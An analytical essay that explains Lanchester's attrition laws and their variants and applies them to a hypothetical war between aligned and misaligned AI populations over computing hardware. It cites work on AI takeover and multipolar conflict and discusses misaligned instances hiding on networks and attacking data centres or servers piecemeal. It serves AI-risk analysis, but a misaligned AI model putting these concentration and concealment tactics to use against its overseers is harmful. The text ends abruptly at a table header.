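# Lanchester's attrition laws and conflict between aligned and misaligned AI systems

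## Attrition models and the two AI populations

Lanchester's laws are differential equations that describe attrition, the gradual removal of each side's units by the other. Frederick Lanchester, an English car designer and aeronautical engineer, published them in the autumn of 1914. The better-known square law makes a force's strength proportional to the square of its numbers, while the linear law makes it proportional to the numbers themselves. Military analysts still use the equations. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists applications to the battles of Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes, and to the war in Ukraine. Other researchers have applied them to fights between animals and to competition between firms.

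It is an open question whether Lanchester's laws could describe a conflict between two populations of AI systems, one that pursues what the people responsible for it intend and one that does not. The answer matters for estimating how much either side would gain from a larger share of the world's computing hardware.

### Lanchester, Trafalgar and Osipov

Armies in 1914 used aeroplanes mostly for scouting, but Lanchester expected the great powers to own thousands of them and fight each other in the air. He wrote about how aircraft would fight in a series of articles in *Engineering* between September and December 1914, and collected them as a book, *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916). In the fifth chapter he digressed to concentration, the rule that a commander should gather the main strength at one point. He complained that writers on strategy treated the word as if it had some virtue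 of its own, and he asked what material advantage concentration gives.

Lanchester argued that greater numbers help little in a fight with swords, because each man faces one opponent and the larger army's extra men stand behind the line. With guns, everyone in the larger force can fire at the smaller one, which therefore takes more fire per head than it can return, and the imbalance grows as its members fall. He thought aircraft would fight as armies with guns do, because a gunner in the air aims at a single machine and attackers can approach from every side, above and below, so almost any number can join in against a few.

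He had no air battles to check this against, so he used a naval example. In October 1805, shortly before Trafalgar, Admiral Nelson wrote down a plan for meeting 46 French and Spanish ships with 40 British ones. If all the ships are equal and the square law holds, a straight fight between two parallel lines destroys the whole British fleet and leaves about 23 enemy ships, the square root of 46² − 40². Nelson planned instead to cut the enemy line in the middle, send 32 ships against the rear 23 and use the other 8 to occupy the leading 23. By the same arithmetic, the 32 destroy the rear half and have about 22 ships left, while the leading half destroys the 8 and has between 21 and 22 left. When the two remaining forces meet, the British win with five or six ships left.

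Lanchester found the numbers in Nelson's plan remarkable. Splitting the enemy fleet in half lowers its total strength the most, and 32 ships is very close to 23 times the square root of two, the force that could destroy one half and then meet the other on equal terms. He concluded that Nelson must have had some equivalent rule. He may be right, but the calculation uses only the planned numbers. In the battle, 27 British ships, in two columns instead of the planned three, met 33 enemy ships, and Lanchester did not try to fit the law to the losses.

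Sir David Henderson, who ran British military aeronautics and wrote the preface to Lanchester's book, thought the square law a most valuable contribution to the art of war. A reviewer in The Spectator (1916) remarked that in practice it was at least as old as Philip of Macedon. But Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, examined data from several air campaigns and found that air combat, the case that prompted Lanchester's theory, does not obey the square law. Attack and defence follow different patterns, and an outnumbered defender does better by dispersing and committing aircraft sparingly.

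M. Osipov, a Russian writer, reached the same equations within a year in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (1915), published as five articles in a military journal between June and October. Lanchester's square law had appeared on 2 October 1914, so Osipov could have seen it. His translators, Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, think he had not, because he cites no earlier work and says he is the first. In some ways he went further than Lanchester. He published formulas for each side's strength at every moment of the fight, and he tested the theory on 38 battles of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which fitted an exponent of 3/2 better than 2. Helmbold and Rehm could not find his full first name or his profession, or learn whether he lived through the war and the revolution.

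Two Americans had reached similar results earlier. Jehu Chase, a naval officer, derived them with calculus in a 1902 staff paper, which the US Navy kept classified until 1972, and Bradley Fiske published a step-by-step version in 1905. Fowler (1995) counts all four men as the theory's main contributors in *De Physica Belli*, a long technical introduction to the subject. People in three countries arrived at much the same equations within about a dozen years, which suggests that the assumptions are natural ones, though it doesn't show that real fights satisfy them.

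### What goes in and what comes out

An attrition model takes as inputs the starting numbers on the two sides, A and B, and the effectiveness, or quality, of their units. Effectiveness is the rate at which one unit removes enemy units, written a for side A and b for side B. The modeller also chooses how losses depend on numbers, and this determines which law applies.

The model then returns a winner, the number of survivors on the winning side and the duration of the fight. The first two come cheaply. In the square and linear laws alike, one quantity stays constant throughout the fight:

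a·Aⁿ − b·Bⁿ

This is the state equation, where n is the numbers exponent, 2 in the square law and 1 in the linear law. If the quantity is positive at the start, A wins a fight to the finish; if it is negative, B wins. Setting the loser's numbers to zero gives the number of survivors. The duration depends on the absolute size of a and b, not only on their ratio. Halving both doubles the duration but doesn't change the winner or the number of survivors. This helps in analyzing a kind of conflict that nobody has observed, because guessing who would win requires a guess at the two sides' relative quality but not at the absolute values of a and b.

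A unit is whatever the modeller counts as one member of a force. Lanchester used soldiers, gun batteries, capital ships and aeroplanes, depending on the fight. The choice can go wrong, and Henderson objected in his preface to one of Lanchester's choices. Lanchester had compared one aeroplane with one cavalryman when working out how many aircraft an army needs. Henderson pointed out that an aeroplane tied up about twelve officers and men and cost more than twenty horses.

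Under the square law, at least, the choice of unit does not change which side wins, provided the modeller rescales numbers and attrition rates consistently. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the example of counting one side in ten-man sections instead of men. That side's numbers fall tenfold, each section removes enemies ten times as fast as one man did, and the enemy takes ten times as long to remove a section. The difference in strength between the sides shrinks by a factor of ten but keeps its sign, so the same side wins. Grouping changes the result only if the members of a group fight better together than apart.

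MacKay also warns against converting good units into a larger number of ordinary ones. Some military courses have taught students to count 20 tanks as 600 soldiers, add them to 1,000 real soldiers and treat the total as 1,600 units. The square law then squares the tanks' quality along with their number, although only the number should be squared. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI systems by counting an instance that does the work of two as two instances.

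Morale, leadership and training have no terms of their own in the equations, and Lanchester thought they could no more be put into an equation than wine could be judged by its weight. When critics called the exercise ridiculous, he replied that governments and newspapers compared numbers of ships and battalions all the time, and that anyone who accepts a head count has already accepted some mathematics. This is a fair answer to the claim that war is beyond calculation, but it doesn't address the narrower objection that the equations describe an unusual sort of fight. MacKay notes that they assume a constant mêlée in which the two forces mix evenly and nobody manoeuvres. He still recommends them, mainly because they make people think about the conditions under which numbers matter.

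### Two populations of AI systems

Suppose the opposing armies are instead two sets of AI instances. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and a company or government with enough hardware can run many instances of the same model at once. The aligned set pursues what the people responsible for it intend, and the misaligned set does not. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses "misaligned" in much the same sense, for systems whose objectives do not reflect the constraints people meant to impose.

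Each side runs on hardware that it controls, and its compute share is that hardware as a fraction of the available AI computing hardware. A side with more compute can run more instances. If both sides run models of the same size, a side with two thirds of the hardware can run twice as many instances as the other.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests one way a misaligned population could come to control hardware. Countries at war may rush capable AI agents into military command, logistics and intelligence, with less care about their safety than in peacetime. This is a hypothesis, and the paper also raises the opposite possibility, that fear of a disastrous failure makes governments at war more cautious about unpredictable systems.

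An instance's effectiveness is the rate at which it takes enemy instances out of action. It might do this by breaking into the machines they run on, cutting off their money or electricity, or directing drones at a data centre. The rate may differ by type of attack, and nobody has measured it for AI systems fighting each other over hardware.

The numbers exponent determines how much extra instances add to a side's strength. Doubling a side's instances doubles its strength under the linear law and quadruples it under the square law. Suppose A has 2,000 instances and B has 1,000, each three times as effective as one of A's, proportions that MacKay uses for an ordinary battle. Under the square law, the ratio of A's strength to B's is 4 to 3, and A wins with 1,000 instances left. Under the linear law, the ratio is 2 to 3, and B wins with about 333 left. To win with half as many instances, a side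 would need instances slightly more than twice as good under the linear law but more than four times as good under the square law, so a lead in hardware would be much harder to overcome with cleverness if the square law held.

### How little has been written on the question

Researchers have applied Lanchester's equations to military robots and to malware, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a version for conflict between aligned and misaligned AI. The nearest formal work leaves out either the numbers or the AI combatants.

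The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come closest, in a draft on whether the future will contain one dominant AI or several. In their basic model, the first advanced AI to appear attacks the second as soon as it can, and the attack succeeds if the second has not yet finished its defence. One AI is left in control whenever the attack time is shorter than the lag between the two AIs' appearance plus the defence time. For example, if the attack takes ten days, the lag is seven days and the defence takes four, the attack finishes one day before the defence is ready. Computing power matters only through its effect on these times, and a successful attack defeats the second AI completely. Since neither side loses units gradually, the model has no numbers exponent to estimate.

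Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a mixed population in which each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. They judge that people would be safer among many such AIs than under a single one, because about a tenth of the many would be on humanity's side. They accept that a long war among the AIs could change this judgment. If the other nine tenths fought as one bloc, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not assume, the aligned tenth could win only if its instances were more than 9 times as effective as its opponents' under the linear law, or more than 81 times as effective under the square law.

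*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between two movements of people, one that wants to restrict AI to uses that support human workers and one that wants unchecked deployment. The AI systems themselves do not fight. Each movement consists of several parts, which fight a series of battles along a line. The odds in each battle depend on the ratio of the two parts' strengths, raised to a power that resembles the numbers exponent. But the winner of a battle loses no strength, so the model has no attrition.

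In the informal essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) considered the premise that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. If that is right, a side that begins with 60 per cent of the resources should end with about 60 per cent of the influence. A fight to the finish does not preserve these shares. If 60 instances fight 40 of equal quality, the 60 destroy the 40 under either law, with about 45 of the 60 surviving under the square law and 20 under the linear law.

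In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Wei Dai doubted that the aligned side could copy its opponent so well. Aligned AIs that defer to their users would inherit the users' mistakes, and people cannot copy a strategy they don't understand. In an attrition model, this handicap would appear as lower effectiveness. If it halved the effectiveness of each aligned instance, the aligned side would need more than twice as many instances as its opponent to win under the linear law, and about 1.4 times as many under the square law.

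## The square law for aimed fire

The square law describes a fight in which both sides shoot at targets they have already located. Each unit removes enemy units at a constant rate, so the numbers on the two sides change as follows:

dA/dt = −b·B

dB/dt = −a·A

The model's main assumption is that one side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting. If B has 20 units and each removes 0.02 enemies a day, A loses 0.4 units a day, whether A has 40 units or 4,000. The Dupuy Institute (2018), a research group that works on data from past battles, ties this assumption to a situation in which shooters know where their opponents are and can switch to a new target after each kill. These shooters always have someone to fire at, so the size of the opposing force doesn't affect how quickly they inflict losses.

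### From the equations to the winner

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dA/dB = b·B / (a·A)

This rearranges to a·A dA = b·B dB, and integrating both sides gives the state equation with n = 2:

a·A² − b·B² = constant

The constant equals a·A₀² − b·B₀², where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. If it is positive, A can never reach zero, because the left-hand side would then be negative. Only B can run out of units, so A wins. Setting B to zero gives the number of survivors:

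A's survivors = √(A₀² − (b/a)·B₀²)

Lanchester also gave a geometric proof for forces of equal quality, representing each force as a square whose side length is the number of units in it. In a short interval, the side of A's square shrinks in proportion to B, so the square loses an area proportional to 2·A·B. The side of B's square shrinks in proportion to A, so it loses the same area, and the difference between the two areas stays constant. The law also nearly holds if the forces exchange fire in rounds. MacKay shows that a·A² − b·B² then shrinks by a fraction ab each round, which is only 1 per cent if each unit removes a tenth of an enemy per round.

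*Aggregated Combat Models* (Caldwell, Hartman and colleagues, 2022), a set of teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, explains that numbers count twice because an extra unit fires at the enemy and also dilutes the enemy's fire against the units already there. A better weapon does only the first. Lanchester's example was a machine-gunner who does as much damage as 16 riflemen in the same time. Matching 1,000 riflemen takes 250 such gunners, not the 63 or so expected from firepower alone. Each gunner draws the fire that the enemy would have spread over four riflemen, and therefore lasts a quarter as long and does as much total damage as four riflemen instead of 16.

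A larger force also wins with fewer losses. Caldwell and colleagues calculate that, against 100 enemies of equal quality, a force of 200 loses 27 units, a force of 300 loses 17 and a force of 500 loses 10.

### The course of the fight

To find the numbers at each moment, differentiate the first equation again and substitute the second, which gives d²A/dt² = ab·A. Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, write the solution as

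A(t) = A₀·cosh(√(ab)·t) − B₀·√(b/a)·sinh(√(ab)·t)

with the same formula for B after swapping A with B and a with b. Here cosh x and sinh x are half the sum and half the difference of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. If A is the stronger side, the fight ends when B reaches zero, at time

t = (1/√(ab)) · artanh(√(b/a)·B₀/A₀)

where artanh is the inverse of the function sinh/cosh.

In an example from Caldwell and colleagues, A has 40 units that each remove 0.01 enemies a day, and B has 20 units that are twice as effective. A wins after about 62 days with 28 units left. If B's units are instead five times as effective as A's, B wins after about 65 days with nine units left.

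When the two strengths are exactly equal, both forces shrink exponentially and neither ever runs out. Lanchester noted that this balance is unstable, because any advantage tends to grow. In the state equation, the product of √a·A − √b·B and √a·A + √b·B is constant. The second factor, a measure of how much force is left on the field, decays at the rate √(ab), so the first factor, A's lead, must grow at the same rate.

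A calculation with these equations has to stop when either side's numbers reach zero. If it continues, as Cangiotti and colleagues show, the loser's numbers become negative and the winner's then increase without limit. The results are also less reliable shortly before that point, because the equations use averages, which Lanchester warned do not hold strictly for small numbers.

### Defeat in sequence

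In MacKay's example, side A has 2,000 units and side B has 1,000 that are three times as effective. If a is set to 1, A's strength is 4 million and B's is 3 million, so if everyone fights at once, A wins with half its units left.

Suppose instead that B fights A's force one half at a time. The first 1,000 of A's units have a strength of 1 million. Destroying them reduces B's strength from 3 million to 2 million, which leaves about 816 units. Destroying the second half reduces B's strength to 1 million, which leaves about 577 units. B wins the war with 58 per cent of its force intact.

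The general rule follows from the same subtraction. In a fight to the finish, the winner's strength falls by exactly the strength of the force it destroys. If A splits into N equal parts, each part has a strength of a·(A₀/N)², so destroying all N of them one by one costs B only

N · a·(A₀/N)² = a·A₀²/N

Splitting the force into N equal parts that fight in turn cuts its strength N-fold. In MacKay's example, B would have 816 units left after fighting A in four parts and 931 after fighting it in ten.

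B can win even if A is split unevenly. When A is divided, its total strength is the sum of the squares of its parts, so B wins if it can fight about 300 of A's 2,000 units separately from the other 1,700, in either order. In Lanchester's example, an army of 50,000 can just match armies of 40,000 and 30,000 in turn, since 5² = 4² + 3². If the two smaller armies join up first, they are almost twice as strong as the larger one. Lanchester also calculated that if Britain divided its navy into two equal fleets too far apart to help each other, they would need about 40 per cent more ships in total to be as strong as a single fleet.

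Splitting does no harm if both sides split in the same proportions and the parts fight at the same time because, as MacKay notes, two identical half-size battles must end as the single large battle would have. In the earlier example, the harm comes from the 1,000 units that stand idle while all of B's units fight. MacKay concludes that a side with more units should bring them all into contact as fast as possible, and that a side with fewer but better units should prevent a general mêlée and fight its opponents a few at a time. The same arithmetic would apply to AI instances, so if an opponent could isolate ten equal data centres and attack them one at a time, the total strength of the instances in them would be a tenth of what it would be if they fought together.

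### Forces of mixed quality

MacKay shows that the square law still holds when a side's units differ in effectiveness, with their average effectiveness in place of a, if enemy fire falls on each type in proportion to its numbers. The mix of types then stays the same as the force shrinks, and so does the average. If A has 100 units with an effectiveness of 1 and 100 with an effectiveness of 9, the average is 5 and the strength of the force is 5 × 200², or 200,000. *A Monte Carlo Model of Lanchester's Square Law* states the law in this form, as the average effectiveness of the units times the square of their number.

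Lanchester's own rule for mixed forces was to add up the square roots of the units' strengths and square the total. For the force above, this gives (100 × 1 + 100 × 3)², or 160,000, which is too low. MacKay credits the correction to John Lepingwell, who re-examined the laws in 1987.

The averaging rule holds only if B spreads its fire evenly. The same force would have a strength of only 120,000 if B could recognise the better units and shoot all of them first, and 280,000 if B destroyed the weaker units first. Being able to tell which enemies are dangerous can therefore matter as much as a large difference in numbers.

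### Counting units

The choice of unit, by contrast, makes no difference to who wins. What holds for ten-man sections holds for groups of any size. If a modeller counts A's soldiers in platoons of k men, the state equation becomes

k·a·(A/k)² − (b/k)·B² = (a·A² − b·B²)/k

which has the same sign as before. The fight also takes the same course, with A's survivors counted in platoons.

This works only if a platoon is equivalent to k separate men. MacKay distinguishes two ways it could be stronger. Men who fight together may do more than k times the damage of one man, or they may protect each other, so that the enemy needs more than k times as long to destroy the group. A group can also be easier to destroy than its members would be separately. If one successful attack on a server disables all k of A's AI instances running on it, and takes no longer than an attack on a single instance, then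 B's effectiveness is the same whether the modeller counts instances or servers. A's strength relative to B's is then only 1/k of what it would be if B had to attack each instance separately.

Thomas Homer-Dixon and Lepingwell, both writing in *International Security* in 1987, criticised the mistake of multiplying numbers by quality before squaring them. This mistake can reverse the predicted winner. In the battle of 2,000 against 1,000, it gives B a strength of 9 million instead of 3 million, so B appears to win easily when it loses.

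The correct conversion uses the square root of a unit's relative effectiveness. A unit that is three times as effective is worth about 1.7 ordinary units, so B's force is equivalent to 1,732 of A's units, short of 2,000. An AI instance that disables enemies twice as fast as another is worth about 1.4 of the slower ones. For a mixed force, the conversion uses the average effectiveness of its units. By the averaging rule, 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, which some military courses count as 1,600 units, have a strength of 1,600 × 1,020, equal to that of about 1,277 soldiers.

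The simple multiplication is right only when a unit's durability rises in proportion to its firepower. If a force consists entirely of tanks, and each tank does 30 times the damage of a soldier and takes 30 times as long to destroy, then each tank is equivalent to 30 soldiers. The mistake is to credit a unit with extra durability when only its firepower has been measured.

### The conditions behind the law

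The state equation holds only if the ratio of a to b stays constant. Darkness that slows both sides equally only prolongs the fight, but changes that help one side more than the other can alter the result. Caldwell and colleagues list movement, supplies and the suppressive effect of fire among the factors the basic model omits, and any of these can favor one side as the battle goes on.

In its simplest form, the law also assumes a fight to the last unit, without reinforcements. To allow for surrender or retreat, Caldwell and colleagues give each side a breakpoint, the number of remaining units at which it stops fighting. A's strength is then a times the difference between the squares of its starting number and its breakpoint. If both sides stop after losing the same fraction of their units, the stronger side still wins. But the larger force in MacKay's example has to lose half its units to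 win, so it would lose if it stopped any earlier while its opponent fought on.

The square law assumes that all units fight throughout the battle. Lanchester noted that a small force is helpless against a huge one only in the open. If the small force has dug in or holds a narrow pass, most of the larger force cannot fire at it, so the extra units add little.

Units in support roles don't shoot, but they may make the others more effective. MacKay considers a force that can divide its units freely between fighting and support. If the effectiveness of the fighting units is proportional to the number of support units per fighting unit, the force is strongest with half its units in support. If a 10 per cent increase in support raises effectiveness by only about 5 per cent, the best share in support is a quarter. The square law therefore implies that the units meant for fighting should fight together,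 not that every available unit should be on the front line.

The square law also assumes that shooters stop firing at a target as soon as it is dead. When several shooters aim at the same enemy, the first to hit makes the others' shots useless, and this happens more often as a large force runs out of targets. *A Modification of Lanchester's Equations* corrects for such inefficiencies when one side greatly outnumbers the other.

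Finally, shooters must find new targets at once, however few are left. This is easy when the targets are battleships in clear weather, but much harder when they are soldiers in a forest or AI instances hidden among ordinary programs on a network. If shooters spend most of their time searching, a force loses units more slowly as its numbers fall, because the remaining units are harder to find. Its loss rate then depends on its own numbers as well as the enemy's, and the square law no longer applies.

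## The linear law, the logarithmic law and the forms between

The linear law describes fights in which targets become harder to find as they run out, and also fights that consist of one-to-one duels. With n = 1, the state equation is

a·A − b·B = constant

### Duels and area fire

Lanchester wrote no equations for combat with swords. Taylor (1980), in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, reads his argument as a claim that the two sides' losses stay in a fixed proportion, however many men each side has. This follows if each unit of the smaller force fights one opponent while the larger force's spare units wait their turn. The number of duels at any moment is min(A, B), the smaller of the two numbers, so

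dA/dt = −b·min(A, B)

dB/dt = −a·min(A, B)

The other route is area fire, in which shooters know roughly where the enemy is and fire into that region without locating anyone. In Taylor's version, the chance that a round hits a particular unit is the unit's exposed area divided by the area of the region. A shooter's effectiveness is this chance multiplied by the number of rounds the shooter fires per day and by the chance that a hit kills.

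Suppose each B unit fires 10 rounds a day into a field of 10,000 square metres, each A unit exposes one square metre, and half of all hits kill. Then b is 0.0005 a day for every target in the field. A shooter removes half a unit a day when the field holds 1,000 of A's units, but only a twentieth of a unit a day when it holds 100. The losses are

dA/dt = −b·A·B

dB/dt = −a·A·B

where a and b are now rates per target as well as per shooter. Spreading A's units over twice the area halves b. MacKay suggests that a tank force can exploit this by fighting from scattered, camouflaged positions, for example along the edge of a wood. If the enemy later learns where to aim, the force has to regroup quickly or risk defeat in parts.

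In both pairs of equations, dividing the first by the second cancels their shared factor and gives dA/dB = b/a. Integrating a·dA = b·dB then gives the linear state equation. The same equation follows whenever the ratio of the two loss rates doesn't depend on the sizes of the two forces. The shared factor could be a constant, as in a narrow pass with room for a fixed number of duels, or the square root of A·B.

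These models give the same winner and number of survivors but different durations. In the narrow pass, the losing side shrinks steadily. Under area fire, as Taylor shows, it never quite reaches zero, because the last few units are hard to hit. Suppose A has 2,000 units and B has 1,000 under area fire, with a at 0.00001 per day and b at 0.00003. B takes about 29 days to destroy the first 1,000 of A's units, 199 days to reduce A to 100, and 650 days to reduce it to one.

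### Search time and density

Taylor lists the exceptions to the rule that aimed fire produces the square law and area fire produces the linear law. Aimed fire follows the linear law if finding a target takes much longer than destroying it and the search time is inversely proportional to the number of targets left. Area fire follows the square law if the survivors close up as their comrades fall. The area they occupy then shrinks along with the force, so a random round is as likely to hit someone late in the fight as at the start.

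A single fight can also move from one law towards the other. Suppose a B unit needs 1,000/A hours to find a target, where A is the number of targets left, and one more hour to destroy it. With 10,000 targets, the search takes six minutes, and halving the number of targets reduces each B unit's rate of destruction by only 8 per cent, which is close to the square law. With 100 targets, the search takes ten hours, and halving the number reduces the rate by 48 per cent, which is close to the linear law. Which law fits a conflict therefore depends on how much each attacker's output falls as targets become scarce, and the type of weapon only partly determines this.

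Taylor treats the square and linear laws as extremes. Under the square law, shooters know at once when a target is dead and move to a live one. Under the linear law for area fire, they get no such feedback and keep firing at places where the targets are already dead. Taylor tentatively suggests that most real combat lies between the two.

### The two-to-one battle again

In MacKay's example, 2,000 A units fight 1,000 B units that are each three times as effective. A wins under the square law, but B wins under the linear law with about 333 survivors.

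In the linear case, B gains nothing by fighting the two halves of A's force separately. B loses 333 units in destroying each 1,000 of A's, whether or not the other 1,000 are present, so it ends with 333 either way. Under the square law, the same manoeuvre turned B's defeat into a victory with 577 survivors.

Under the linear law, sending more units doesn't reduce the winner's losses, though it would under the square law. In Taylor's example, a force that destroys all 100 enemy units of equal quality loses 100 of its own, whether it started with 150, 250 or 500.

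A small, skilled force therefore does better under the linear law, even when it would win under both. If B's units were five times as effective as A's, B would win with 447 survivors under the square law and 600 under the linear law.

### The logarithmic law

Taylor credits the logarithmic law to a 1953 work by Peterson. Each side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's:

dA/dt = −b·A

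dB/dt = −a·B

Dividing and integrating as before gives

a·ln A − b·ln B = constant

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each side loses a fixed fraction of its units per day, so neither ever runs out, and the outcome depends on who gives up first. If both sides stop after losing half their units, B wins whenever b is greater than a, whatever the starting numbers. In the two-to-one battle, B still has 794 units when A is down to 1,000. If A had started with 200,000 units, B would still have 794 when A was down to 100,000.

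Peterson meant this to describe only the opening of a small battle. All the weapons are within range of each other, but cover and camouflage hide every unit from its opponents. The first unit to reveal its position is the first to be hit, and a larger force has more units that might reveal theirs. The chance that A suffers the first loss is b·A/(b·A + a·B), so if all units are equally easy to spot, a group of five tanks facing one has a five in six chance of losing the first tank.

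Peterson had some evidence for this from tank combat in north-west Europe during the Second World War, which he summarised in a 1967 letter, *On the “Logarithmic Law” of Attrition and its Application to Tank Combat*. When one tank met several, the first kill seemed to follow the logarithmic law, but the second came closer to the square law. Data on later kills were too sparse to use. One would expect this order if the first shots reveal where everyone is. The analyst H. K. Weiss also saw a tendency towards the logarithmic law in the largest battles of the American Civil War. According to Taylor, Weiss's explanation was that formations fight less efficiently as they grow, so their own vulnerability becomes the main cause of their losses.

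As with the linear law, different equations can lead to the logarithmic state equation. Hartley and Kruse (1989), in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, obtain it from losses proportional to A²·B on one side and A·B² on the other. These losses depend on enemy numbers, but the common factor of A·B cancels when one loss rate is divided by the other. Hartley and Kruse concluded that their historical data, which recorded only the forces at the start and end of each battle, could not show which differential equations had produced the losses.

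### A general exponent

The analyst Jerome Bracken put all three laws into one pair of equations, which MacKay describes:

dA/dt = −b·B^p·A^q

dB/dt = −a·A^p·B^q

Here p measures how strongly a side's losses rise with enemy numbers, and q how strongly they rise with its own. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

dA/dB = (b/a)·(B/A)^(p−q)

and therefore a·A^(p−q) dA = b·B^(p−q) dB. Integrating raises each power by one, so the state equation is

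a·Aⁿ − b·Bⁿ = constant, with n = 1 + p − q

The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, so n = 2. Area fire has p = q = 1, so n = 1. The logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1, so n = 0, and integrating gives logarithms instead of powers.

Misprints of the exponents are common. MacKay's note gives the exponent for unaimed fire as 0, although the formula in the same paragraph gives 1. Das's *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* at one point assigns p = 0 and q = 1 to the square law, but in its own equations those values produce the logarithmic law.

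The exponents p and q affect who wins only through their difference. The exponent n can take any value, including fractions such as Osipov's 3/2. B wins a fight to the finish if b/a is greater than (A₀/B₀)ⁿ. In the two-to-one battle, where B's units are three times as effective, B wins if n is below about 1.58, the value at which 2ⁿ equals 3, and A wins if n is above it. At n = 1.5, B wins with about 148 units left.

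The exponent also determines whether a side benefits from concentrating its forces. Taylor uses the ratio dA/dB, the number of units A loses for each B unit it destroys. By the formula above, this ratio is (b/a)·(B/A)^(n−1). If A doubles its numbers, the ratio halves under the square law, stays the same under the linear law and doubles under the logarithmic law.

The same reasoning extends the rule for divided forces. If A splits into N equal parts that fight in turn, its total strength becomes

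N·a·(A₀/N)ⁿ = a·A₀ⁿ / N^(n−1)

Splitting A's force into four parts cuts its strength to a quarter at n = 2 and to a half at n = 1.5, has no effect at n = 1, and doubles its strength at n = 0.5. A commander whose losses followed a law with any exponent below 1 should therefore feed units into the battle a few at a time, contrary to the usual advice to concentrate them.

A further route to the linear law involves losses that the enemy's main force doesn't cause. Taylor considers aimed fire combined with sickness, accidents and desertion, or with artillery that is out of the enemy's reach. Each side's loss rate then has two terms, one proportional to enemy numbers and one to its own:

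dA/dt = −b·B − e·A

dB/dt = −a·A − f·B

The state equation is usually complicated, but if e·f equals a·b, the two loss rates stay in a constant ratio and the linear law holds. In the simplest case, all four coefficients are equal and both sides lose units at the same rate, proportional to A + B.

### A hidden force against an open one

So far both sides have fought under the same conditions. S. J. Deitchman considered an ambush, in which they do not, in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). A hidden force H can see its targets and uses aimed fire, with each unit removing h enemies per hour. An open force O knows only the general area the shots come from and searches it with area fire, at a rate c for each shooter and each hidden target:

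dO/dt = −h·H

dH/dt = −c·O·H

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels H and gives dH/dO = c·O/h. This rearranges to h·dH = c·O·dO, and integrating gives

h·H − c·O²/2 = constant

The hidden side, H, therefore wins a fight to the finish if h·H is greater than c·O²/2 at the start. Although the open side's strength grows with the square of its numbers and the hidden side's only in proportion to its numbers, c is usually so small that the hidden side can win even when heavily outnumbered.

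For example, suppose 20 hidden fighters ambush 100 soldiers. Each fighter removes 0.05 soldiers an hour, and c is 0.0001, so each soldier removes 0.002 fighters an hour at the start and fewer later. Then h·H is 1 and c·O²/2 is 0.5, so the hidden fighters win with ten survivors. If the soldiers could see the fighters and were equally good shots, the square law would apply and they would win with 98 survivors.

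To break even against 20 hidden fighters, the open side needs about 141 soldiers. With 200 it wins and keeps 141, but only if they stay together. If they march in two columns of 100, the fighters lose ten destroying each column, and the battle is a draw. The hidden side can divide its force without this penalty. If the 20 fighters form two bands of ten and fight the original 100 soldiers in turn, the first band and the soldiers destroy each other, leaving ten fighters, the same number as when all 20 fight together.

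Deitchman concluded that guerrillas can defeat a regular force that has more men and better weapons. He thought the regulars could win by choosing weapons, countertactics and group sizes to suit each engagement. He found it extremely difficult to reduce the high ratio of regulars to guerrillas that successful campaigns had needed.

The equations can also apply outside guerrilla warfare. Taylor describes an earlier use of them for an assault on prepared positions, in which the attackers are exposed and the defenders are hard to find. They may also suit AI instances that hide on a network. Their weakness is that they keep h and c constant, although a hidden force may lose its cover. Zuparic, Shelyag and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries*, mention later versions that explore the role of intelligence in counter-insurgency.

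In Zuparic and colleagues' own model, civilians raise or lower each side's effectiveness and withdraw their support from a side that grows too large. One force starts at twice the size of the other, and both have the same basic lethality. The larger force wins if civilians tolerate forces up to its starting size, but loses if they tolerate only half that.

### Saturation

When one side is far larger than the other, only so many of its units can reach a target at once. The rest wait in reserve, so the smaller side's losses depend only on how many targets it presents.

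MacKay works out a case in which A has a huge advantage in numbers and B in quality. Suppose only one A unit can attack each B unit at a time. B's units, meanwhile, have targets all around them and find fewer as A's force shrinks. With A₀ as A's starting number,

dB/dt = −a·B

dA/dt = −b·B·A/A₀

B declines exponentially, as B₀·e^(−at). Substituting this into the second equation and integrating gives

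A = A₀·exp[ −(b·B₀)/(a·A₀) · (1 − B/B₀) ]

where exp[x] means eˣ. The important quantity is b·B₀/(a·A₀), the ratio of the two sides' strengths under the linear law. If it is well above 1, A's force collapses before B has lost half its units.

Suppose A has 10,000 units and B has 100 that are each 500 times as effective. By the square law, A is 20 times as strong and should win easily. Under saturation, A is down to 821 units by the time B is down to 50. If the crowding ends at that point and the square law applies from then on, B's strength is nearly twice A's, and B wins.

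B would still lose if A could bring all its units to bear much earlier. B also needs a very large advantage in quality. If B's units are only 200 times as effective as A's, A still has 3,679 units when B is down to 50, and A wins, although the linear law favours B by two to one. MacKay likewise warns that the smaller side may win the early stages and lose the battle.

Robert Helmbold, one of Osipov's translators, proposed a more gradual form of saturation, which Taylor describes. He multiplied each unit's effectiveness by the ratio of enemy numbers to its own side's numbers, raised to a power s:

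dA/dt = −b·(A/B)^s·B

dB/dt = −a·(B/A)^s·A

If s is ½ and A outnumbers B four to one, each A unit is half as effective as it would be in an even fight, and each B unit is twice as effective. These equations are Bracken's with p = 1 − s and q = s, so the exponent n is 2 − 2s. As crowding becomes more severe, n falls from 2 at s = 0 to 1 at s = ½ and 0 at s = 1. Estimating how much strength a side gains from extra AI instances would therefore require knowing how many of them can attack the same target at once.

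| Mechanism | A's loss rate | B's loss rate | Numbers exponent |
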